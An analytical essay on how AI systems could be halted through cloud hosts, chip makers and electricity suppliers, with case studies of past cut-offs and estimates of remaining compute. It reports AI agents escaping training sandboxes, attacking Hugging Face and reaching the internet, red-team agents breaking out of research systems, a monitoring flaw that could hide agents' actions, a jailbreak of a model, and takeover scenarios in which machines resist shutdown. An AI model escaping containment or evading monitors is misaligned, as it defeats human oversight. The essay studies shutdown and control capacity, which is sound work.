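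The United States took a first step in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which would have made hosts verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. The government has since revoked the order. Heim and colleagues also accept that a developer could split its work among several hosts or move to a country with weaker rules, and they think the scheme needs international agreement to succeed. Google and Meta run their own AI on their own machines, so the rules would also have to cover a company's internal use, and the company would be checking itself.

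This proposal is meant for enforcing rules against known offenders, with time to investigate. An emergency halt would be more hurried and would affect many tenants who had broken no rule. Record-keeping might then be the most useful of the four roles, because a host that had already asked its large tenants which of their systems supported hospitals or water supplies could leave those running. Starting to ask on the day of the emergency would probably be too late.

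Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use. He judges that 15 are already deployable, meaning that at least one large provider sells a product that could serve as a basis. One of the 15 is an off switch, which covers slowing a customer's access, suspending it, retiring a model and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform. The company documents he cites describe suspending customers and retiring old models, but none describes closing a whole platform, the measure closest to a halt.

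He then considers who might try to get around each measure. Most of the measures work reasonably well against an ordinary user with few resources. Against a state that runs AI systems on its own machines, he rates 17 of the 20 as inadequate, including the off switch, and the other three as only partly effective. The measures rely on the host's cooperation, and here the host is the adversary. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, leave a similar gap because anyone with suitable hardware can run them without an account. He concludes that control through the large platforms is necessary but not sufficient.

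These are one researcher's judgements about product documents, and he did not test whether any of the switches worked. A second person rated seven of the 20 measures for readiness and gave the same rating on five. The conclusion about states that own their machines hardly depends on the exact scores, though, because those states have no account that an American company could suspend.

Retraining a model can remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests, but not the cloud host's power to suspend the customer, because that power lies outside the model. The host should also be able to suspend a customer whose model has learned bad behaviour without anyone intending it, as long as the model has not gained control of the host's own systems.

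### New chips and old chips

A state that hosts its own AI still needs chips, so chip makers may be the next place to intervene. They can stop deliveries quickly and choose whom to refuse. US export controls distinguish between countries and between generations of chips. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would stop sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

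Some buyers evade such embargoes. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cited a *Financial Times* investigation that found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. Typically, a shell company in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on, then disappears. Buyers can also rent chips abroad. Some Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for that reason, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

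Even an embargo without leaks would stop only the flow of new chips. The existing stock would go on running until it wore out. If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year, at a constant rate, the number left after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀ e^(−ft),

where N₀ is the number at the start. Half of them remain when e^(−ft) equals ½, which happens after ln 2 / *f* years, or about 0.69 divided by *f*.

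Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models gives figures from which one can estimate *f*. During 54 days of training with 16,384 H100 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times, and faults in the chips' memory another 72 times. If each of these 220 faults affected a different chip, the annual rate was about 9%, and half the chips would remain after 7.7 years. The true time may well be longer, because some chips work again after a restart or repair. If 3% failed permanently each year, half would remain after 23 years. The formula leaves out the possibility that old chips fail more often than new ones, which would shorten these times.

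If all chip makers had stopped deliveries at the end of 2025, every existing AI system could have continued to run. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and data centres had yet to install 4 to 8 million of them, so the computing capacity in operation would at first have risen. If 9% of the chips failed each year, a little over 18 million would have been left in December 2026, and half the original stock would have lasted until 2033.

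The embargo would still have greatly slowed the growth of compute. If sales in 2026 grew at their recent rate, total compute would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and the embargo would have prevented almost two-thirds of that total. An embargo could therefore keep the problem from growing early in Christiano's story, but it would be of little use later, when people wanted to stop machines already installed.

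Suppliers can also let equipment they have already sold wear out by refusing to maintain it. An earlier version of another bill, the Match Act, would have banned servicing certain chipmaking machines that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML had already sold to China. Eastland reports that the latest version allows such service with US permission. A chip maker could similarly withhold replacement parts and software updates, but the chips would run for a long time without updates.

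### Chips that reveal their location or need a licence

Chip makers would have more power over chips in use if they built controls into them. The simplest proposal is a location check. According to Transformer, modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, so a trusted server at a known place can send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres from the server.

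Say the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. A reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since the network may be congested. The check also fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from a computer in Malaysia.

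A location check finds a chip but doesn't stop it, so some researchers have proposed chips that need a licence to run. The chip maker or a regulator would issue a digital licence valid for, say, 30 days, and the chip would slow down or stop unless the issuer renewed it. If renewals were spread evenly over the month, half the chips would stop within 15 days of the issuer ending renewals and all of them within 30, whereas an embargo would take years to have the same effect. The licences would also work on a chip whose host refused to cooperate, unless the chip's owner found a way around the licence check. Ansari treats off switches in hardware as the chip-level counterpart of a host's power to suspend a customer.

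Older chips lack such a lock, but this might not matter for long because the industry is growing so fast. At the recent rate of growth, chips from the first two years after the lock is introduced would provide 84% of the world's AI compute.

Nvidia has publicly refused to build kill switches. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible back doors in its H20 chip, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. He argued that hackers and hostile states could also exploit a hidden control. He did not object to optional software that the chips' owner controls, such as tools that monitor a data centre's equipment.

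Nvidia has since accepted more tracking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software lets Nvidia confirm a chip's identity and location when US officials carry out an inspection. The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, together they would provide only about 2% of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia also plans to inspect sites in person, but has not said what would happen to a customer that failed to comply.

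Congress may soon require chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. The department would also study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

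By November 2026 the Senate had put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). People who spoke anonymously to Eastland said that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final text. The Act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

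None of these provisions would let anyone turn off a chip. They would also apply only to exports, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The act might still make later controls easier to introduce, because a government has to know where particular chips are before it can stop them.

### Cutting the power

A data centre needs electricity every second, whoever owns the chips and whatever software they run. A utility can disconnect a large customer by opening switches at a substation, often by remote control and within seconds. Grid operators already cut off whole neighbourhoods when demand threatens to exceed supply, because otherwise the entire grid might collapse. Reducing a customer's supply in this way is called curtailment.

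Texas set rules for cutting power to large electricity customers, including data centres, in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. It covers new customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that allows the utility to cut their supply when the grid operator orders blackouts. In an emergency, the operator can also direct large customers with backup generators to switch to them or use less power. A separate voluntary programme pays customers to reduce their demand when they are given at least 24 hours' notice.

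The law is meant to protect the grid, so it is a poor tool for stopping AI. A data centre can meet the grid operator's needs by switching to its own generators, without stopping its chips. An order to stop computing because an AI system was dangerous would need a different legal basis.

Batteries usually power a data centre for the first few minutes of a power cut while its diesel generators start. After that, it can run for as long as it has fuel. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts needs about 25,000 litres an hour, or nearly a full road tanker. Anyone trying to shut it down by cutting the power would also have to stop the fuel deliveries. Losing the grid may have little effect on a site that generates its main supply with gas turbines, as SpaceX's Colossus 1 did in its early months. The owner of the gas pipeline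 would be better placed than the utility to shut down such a site.

A power cut also affects everyone in the building. The utility knows how many megawatts a site draws, but not what the electricity is for unless the customer says so. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power utility, has a special rate for companies that use at least 50 kilowatts of capacity for cryptocurrency, and relies on customers to declare this use. Heim and colleagues note that the European Union requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy consumption and data traffic. These reports would not show which AI systems were running.

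Researchers have identified types of computing work from power measurements alone, but they had detailed readings from the machines. The meter at the substation measures only the combined use of all the tenants in the building. Cutting power is therefore most useful as a last resort against a host that refuses to act or has lost control of its own machines, and only if the authorities can also reach the generators.

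The delays in the table are rough estimates, counted from the moment of the decision.

| Supplier | Action | Delay | Selectivity | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Suspend the account and revoke credentials | Minutes, or hours for some credentials | One customer | Models already running may continue |
| Host | Stop machines through the control plane | Seconds to minutes | One customer or machine | Copies on other hosts' machines continue |
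| Host | Cut the network | Seconds to minutes | One customer or a whole building | Work inside the machines can continue |
| Host | Disconnect the building | Minutes to hours | Everyone in the building | Ordinary services stop too |
| Chip maker | Stop deliveries | Years: half the chips remain after 7.7 years if 9% fail annually | One country or customer | Chips already sold continue to run |
| Chip maker | Let on-chip licences expire (proposed) | Up to 30 days with monthly licences | One chip | Older chips have no such lock, and Nvidia opposes kill switches |
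| Power supplier | Disconnect the site | Seconds at the substation, but hours or days for the chips if generators take over | Everyone on the site | Batteries, generators and on-site power plants |

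## What happened when AI or cloud services were cut off on purpose?

Cloud hosts and AI developers have already cut off services in several of these ways, usually targeting one customer or one model at a time. The cut-offs mostly worked, and most of the people affected soon found a substitute. Nobody has tried to stop many AI developers at once, and no host is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models).

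### Customers that lost a supplier

In January 2021, Amazon Web Services stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January, Amazon told Parler that it had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Amazon acted without an order from a court or an official. It gave notice on a Saturday evening, and Parler went offline around midnight on Sunday, a little over a day later.

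Amazon offered to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move, but several large hosts refused to take Parler on. Apple and Google had removed the Parler app from their stores at about the time Amazon suspended its service. Parler sued Amazon, and on 21 January a federal judge declined to order the service restored. The site returned on 15 February, after five weeks, with a small Californian host called SkySilk. Social networks run on ordinary servers, which are plentiful, so the move took this long largely because few companies wanted Parler as a customer.

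On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September, 50 days after the report, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. No government had ordered this, and Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel.

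Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records during the review and had not looked at the customer's data. A host can enforce its rules without reading what its customers store, but in this case Microsoft needed journalists' reporting to know what to investigate. The unit had already moved its data by the time Microsoft acted. According to the Guardian's sources, up to 8,000 terabytes left Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report, and the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon.

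An AI model would be much easier to move. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about a week to transfer 8,000 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which the same connection could transfer in under three minutes. A developer that expected its host to cut it off could easily get its model out in time, but finding enough chips to run it would be harder.

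On 22 July 2025, Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and employees lost their email and the Teams messaging service. Four days earlier, the European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Nayara said that Microsoft gave no warning and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the accounts by 30 July. The refinery kept running throughout because its control systems were separate from its office software.

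In a similar case at the International Criminal Court, it is unclear who cut off the chief prosecutor's email. The United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft confirmed that Khan had been disconnected, but said that it had discussed the matter with the court throughout and had never suspended its services to the court itself. Both versions could be true if the court removed Khan's account to avoid losing everyone else's. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative.

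### When the supplier is a model developer

Model developers can cut off customers too. Cursor is a program that helps people write software with AI models from several developers. After OpenAI's competitor SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date. This was a commercial decision that no government required, and the 76 days' notice gave Cursor's customers time to choose another model.

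In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, less than a week's notice before withdrawing most of its direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that sold Claude and let users connect through their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored the access.

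Neither decision stopped any machines. A developer that turns one customer away can use the same chips to serve others. Windsurf's attempts to get Claude elsewhere also show that a customer cut off by the developer may still be able to get the model if cloud companies sell it.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to restrict its newest model, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone in response. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to point out weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

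Officials first spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove it. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic said the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and took effect immediately. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models.

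The directive barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many requests also come from software that companies have built on Claude, which makes it harder to know who is asking. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients to check their internal tools and autonomous agents for hidden connections to the two models. The firm described the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

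The effect on users depended on how they reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, sessions already under way ended with an error, but new ones used Claude Opus 4.8 or another model the user had chosen, according to 9to5Mac. Requests sent directly from other companies' software failed. The shipping clerk could have carried on in Anthropic's app by starting a new session. But if the firm had connected Fable 5 to its own booking software, that software would have stopped rebooking containers until someone selected a different model or a built-in fallback took over.

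Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so the case shows that a developer can withdraw a very widely used model within hours. But the company's other models stayed available, and the chips that had been running Fable 5 could presumably run those instead. Anthropic also found in tests that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the controls lifted. If the result is correct, removing Fable 5 did little to prevent the misuse that had alarmed officials.

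*Investor and Informant* (2026), AI Central's commentary on the affair, reports that within a day the Chinese developer Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and presented the ban as evidence that foreign customers could not rely on American AI. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released an open-weight coding model with a trillion parameters. Models of that size take months to build, so the ban can hardly have caused either release, but it gave Anthropic's customers a reason to try them. Critch worries that a rival will take over from any AI system that people shut down, and that rival could already be in development before the shutdown.

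On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it returned to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards. The cut-off had therefore covered the main places where customers could buy Fable 5.

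Anthropic made concessions to get there. It added a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also led to more blocking of harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice halted some of its own work after AI agents got out of the environments in which it was training or testing them. The first incident was an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July, so a halt then would have come a week after the attack ended. When Hugging Face first described the breach, it did not know which AI model was responsible, according to Scientific American, so it could not have told anyone which developer to stop.

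OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Nobody outside the company appears to have ordered either pause.

Restarting the work took longer. OpenAI soon found a more limited way for the models to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. A significant number were still paused on 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI owned the models and knew what each workload was for, but a host that had stopped hundreds of customers would have to make the same decisions with far less information.

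The August post also set out an emergency procedure. Monitoring software checks for signs that a model is breaking its limits, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting them. If the software detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary by a model, it pages the staff. They have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

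About a month later, on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got limited access to the internet and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The control plane commands described earlier take seconds or minutes, so most of the delay probably came from the people and procedures involved in using them. OpenAI was stopping its own model, on its own systems, during a period of heightened vigilance.

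OpenAI abandoned that model and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September and set two conditions for ending it: proof that it had closed the gap, and further attempts to break its defences. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which OpenAI disclosed on 23 October. By then it had barred its training systems from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

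Customers may not have noticed OpenAI's pauses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed training and "internal inference", which suggests that the pause applied to its own research and not to the public service. The pauses are evidence that a developer will interrupt valuable research when it is worried, but not that it would turn off the products its customers pay for.

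The table compares the eight cases. Notice means the time between the warning and the cut-off.

| Who lost service | Who acted | On whose order | Notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | Amazon, as host | Its own decision | Just over a day | Back after 5 weeks with another host |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft, as host | Its own decision, after press reports | A public review lasting weeks | Had already moved its data |
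| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, as host of email and office software | Its own decision, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Restored by Microsoft after 8 days |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Microsoft or the court (disputed) | Unclear, but after US sanctions | Unknown | Moved to Proton Mail |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic, as model developer | Its own decision | Less than a week | Restored after about 6 weeks |
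| Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI, as model developer | Its own decision | 76 days | Planned for 12 November |
| Users of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic, as model developer | US Commerce Department | Hours at most | Restored after about 18 days |
| OpenAI's researchers, September 2026 | OpenAI, as model developer | Its own decision | None | Resumed after 11 days |

### Why no frontier developer has been a test case

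Amazon had the best opportunity to cut off a frontier developer in June 2026, because it hosts much of Anthropic's computing and its own researchers had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. It shared the findings with the government and did not suspend Anthropic's account. AI Central says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, while a source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for its opinion. Anthropic itself disabled the model after receiving a legal order, so Amazon never had to decide whether to force the shutdown.

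Cutting off Anthropic would have been expensive for Amazon. Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, which in April 2026 committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's computers, according to AI Central. Parler was a small customer by comparison. A host might cut off a developer of Anthropic's size only if a government ordered it to, and perhaps only after challenging the order in court. Amazon also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so suspending Anthropic on its own initiative would look suspicious even if Amazon had a good reason.

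It is also unclear how long a frontier developer would be offline. Anthropic could copy its model to another host in minutes, but it could not replace Amazon's chips as quickly. Even SpaceX's Colossus 1, which Anthropic already rents, has less than two-thirds of the computing power of Amazon's Indiana campus. A developer with several hosts would probably keep a reduced service running on the remaining ones and spend months looking for more chips. Parler's five weeks offline are a poor guide because Parler had no other host at first, which lengthened its outage, but needed only ordinary servers, which shortened it.

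Customers that moved elsewhere all went to a supplier that was still operating. Parler found SkySilk, Nayara found Rediff, and Fable 5's users could use Opus 4.8. A halt by every large host at once might be much more effective than any of these cut-offs, but the hosts would have to act together. In 2021, Apple, Google and Amazon all cut off Parler within a few days without any apparent agreement, because they were reacting to the same event. They had little to lose, whereas hosts that cut off their largest AI customers would give up billions of dollars.

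The people and companies in these cases also fought back only by legal means. They sued, complained or took their business elsewhere. None of them attacked the supplier's systems to keep their own running, as the machines do in the later part of Christiano's story.

OpenAI's preparations for restarting its training give a little evidence about such a contest. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved from one system to another and reached the internet. OpenAI says that it fixed the flaws and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in 2026 had found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.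 OpenAI told them that it had since repaired the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. If a host's monitoring had a similar flaw, its staff might not notice what agents were doing in time to stop them.

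## Would stopping a few hosts stop an AI-run economy?

Critch objects to shutting down one company because its rivals would take over its customers. But if ten automated logistics firms all rent from the same five hosts, and all five hosts stop at once, none of the ten firms can take over another's customers.

A halt of this kind would spare officials most of the work that makes the firms in the failure stories so hard to stop, such as finding out which of the ten was dangerous, what its software was trying to achieve and who was legally responsible for it. Making each firm's AI safe or suing each firm could take years, whereas the hosts could act within minutes. The halt would also reach firms unknown to officials, as long as they rented from one of the five. A new logistics firm can replace a closed one within weeks, but a new host with millions of chips would take longer to start up.

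### The capacity that would remain

The five hyperscalers own 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks. If they stopped all of it, 29% would still run. This is the residual capacity. To judge how much it is, one can ask when the whole world last had so little. If the world's compute grows *g*-fold a year, then *t* years ago it was g^(−t) times what it is now. That equals 0.29 when

t = ln(1/0.29) / ln g ≈ 1.24 / ln g.

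The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if the five owners had stopped at the end of 2025, the world's AI compute would have fallen back 1.1 years, to its level in about November 2024. Epoch AI's latest figure, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold growth in a year, which would make the setback 1.3 years. At fourfold annual growth, OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025, it would be 0.9 years.

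People already used AI widely in November 2024, when ChatGPT was two years old. If 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, the capacity outside the five companies would have been about 4.6 million. OpenAI was using some 870,000 at the time to serve around a billion people, so that capacity could have supported about five services of that size. The figure may be a little higher, because Epoch AI does not count every chip and the ones it misses probably belong to smaller owners.

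The table shows what other groups of owners could achieve, assuming 2.6-fold growth. Growth was faster in 2023, so the last two rows probably go back too far.

| Who stops | Compute still running | When the world last had that much |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the five, without Google | 54% | 8 months earlier |
| All five | 29% | 1.3 years earlier |
| All five and SpaceX | 26% | 1.4 years earlier |
| Every owner outside China, if China has 10% | 10% | 2.4 years earlier |
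| Every owner outside China, if China has 5% | 5% | 3.1 years earlier |

The remaining capacity would also grow. The hosts still open would have to add 71% of the original stock to make up for the loss. If chip makers kept up their deliveries and sold everything to these hosts, this would take ln(1.71) / ln(2.6) years at 2.6-fold annual growth, or a little under seven months. Finding enough buildings and electricity would probably take longer. Even so, a halt by the hosts alone might not last a year, and a government that wanted more time would have to stop chip makers from supplying the hosts that stayed open.

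Of the ten logistics firms, the few with machines elsewhere would survive and take on as many stranded customers as they could. Critch's process would continue on a smaller scale and then recover. But even a temporary loss of 71% would do far more than closing one firm in ten, since the survivors could not absorb the lost work immediately. Early in Christiano's story, when experts could still understand the new factories, seven months might be very useful.

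### Would all five owners comply?

If Google refused to take part, the halt would cover only 46% of the world's AI compute. A refusal by Oracle would matter much less, because Oracle owns about 6% of that compute.

If each of the five hosts had a 90% chance of complying, and each decided independently, the chance that all five complied would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Officials would then face a 41% chance that at least one host refused.

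An order from one government would make the decisions less independent. All five companies are American, so they would be subject to the same law, see the same evidence of danger, and take their objections to the same courts. Suppose the order has a 90% chance of being legally sound and convincing. If it is, each host has a 99% chance of complying, and if it isn't, none complies. Each host's overall chance of complying is then 89%, almost the same as before, but the chance that all five comply rises to 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or 86%.

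A shared order also makes complete failure more likely. Five independent hosts would all refuse once in 100,000 attempts, but in the example with a single order they all refuse one time in ten. A judge who suspended the order would release all five hosts at once. Whether the order helps therefore depends on how much compute has to stop. A government that needs to stop only a third of the world's AI compute has a 97% chance of success if the hosts decide independently and a 90% chance with the single order. If it needs all five hosts to stop, the order is clearly better.

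These probabilities are invented. The closest real case is Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, but it is a poor guide to them because Anthropic kept its other models and its customers. A host that switched off all its AI machines would lose far more.

A host that joined the shutdown could also earn far more by switching its machines back on. Suppose customers kept spending as much on compute as before, but only 29% of it was still running. The price would rise to 3.4 times its old level. If Google then switched its machines back on, 54% of the original compute would be on the market at 1.9 times the old price, and Google would collect 46% of all the money instead of 25%. The same temptation tends to break up cartels. The price might rise much further if companies couldn't do without AI and spent more than before. In 2026 rents for AI chips rose by about 30% when demand merely outgrew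 supply.

Small hosts outside the agreement would profit even without cheating. Officials would therefore need penalties larger than those profits, and each host would want proof that its competitors' machines were off.

High prices would also affect which AI systems kept running. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to make the most capable AI more expensive for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models. The shipping clerk might lose the AI assistant within the first hour. A large automated company could probably outbid the clerk's employer for the remaining machines, so a partial halt might not stop the systems people had feared most.

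### What would keep running

Some of the remaining hosts could run the most capable models at full scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, a company outside the five. In May 2026 SpaceX was aiming to expand it to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for all of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025. Anthropic already rents part of the site, and in April 2026 it joined OpenAI as a customer of CoreWeave, so both developers have machines outside the five companies. Neither could have served all its customers from these machines, but each could have kept serving its best-paying ones. Since SpaceX and CoreWeave are American too, a government could easily add them to the order, but the hundred or so smaller providers would take more work.

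Many companies also own servers, but they would mostly have to run open-weight models on them, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic seldom hand over copies of their best models. The main constraint is memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter needs 500 gigabytes, which fits into a single server with eight H100 chips (640 gigabytes). A manufacturer with a few dozen such servers could continue to plan production, write software and answer its staff's questions. It could not take over the work of a large public service or train a leading model.

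Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. In October, it put the gap at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. Stopping every closed model would therefore set back the AI available to a well-equipped company by about half a year.

A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold a model of about 50 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading open-weight models. Specialised AI chips are also tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than ordinary processors, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The clerk could use a laptop to draft emails or rebook containers one at a time. But an automated company that needed thousands of AI agents working at once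 would need many laptops exchanging data over slow home connections.

An American order would not reach Chinese hosts. They could run Chinese models for Chinese companies and perhaps rent spare machines to foreigners at the new, higher prices. Their capacity is modest for now. A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies that rent machines abroad from one of the five would lose access to those machines.

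Robots usually handle balance, grip and emergency braking on their own chips because they cannot always wait for a distant computer. A robot arm moving at two metres per second travels 20 centimetres in the tenth of a second that a data centre might take to reply. If the hosts were stopped, a driverless lorry could still avoid a pedestrian and a warehouse robot could still put down a crate, but machines that receive their routes or orders from a data centre would soon run out of instructions. A robot that also plans on board could work for much longer. The guards at a fortified factory in Critch's version 1d would presumably plan on board, since their builders expect a war.

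Of these survivors, copies on personal computers would probably be the hardest to stop. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, discuss emergencies in an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). They consider it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down a dangerous AI system that runs only in data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers. They suggest further research into methods including cutting off parts of the electricity grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons that reach almost every computer. All of these would greatly damage everything else that uses electricity.

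### An off switch shared by several states

An American halt would leave China's AI running, and at the midpoint of Christiano's story, fear of this prevents a shutdown. MIRI, which thinks the current course of AI development will probably lead to human extinction, wants states to prepare a joint halt before they agree on whether they need one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls these preparations an off switch, which covers the technical, legal and institutional means by which a legitimate authority could stop all dangerous AI development and use worldwide. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states.

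The proposed off switch would have several settings, which could differ in duration and scope. Emergency measures to contain an immediate danger would be followed by a pause of months or years, then a moratorium that might last decades. During the moratorium, people could still use narrow AI systems, for example in medicine. The plan mainly aims to stop AI from becoming more capable, so it differs from switching off an economy that AI already runs. But it also calls for the ability to stop systems in use, because training limits would come too late for a dangerous system that already exists.

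Barnett and Scher consider a plan in which the United States pauses first. If American developers had a large enough lead over Chinese ones, the country could pause alone for a while and use the time to negotiate. Making that sacrifice would also show other governments that it took the danger seriously. Without that lead, both countries would have to pause together. American ownership of most AI hardware would make a US pause easier, but it wouldn't persuade China to join.

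*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 measures that governments might need. It gives preliminary ratings of the technology for each, with 15 rated as ready, 12 as needing significant work and 8 as lacking even a working prototype. The table gives the ratings for nine measures and compares each with what is known about ownership.

| Measure | Readiness | Does concentration make it easier? |
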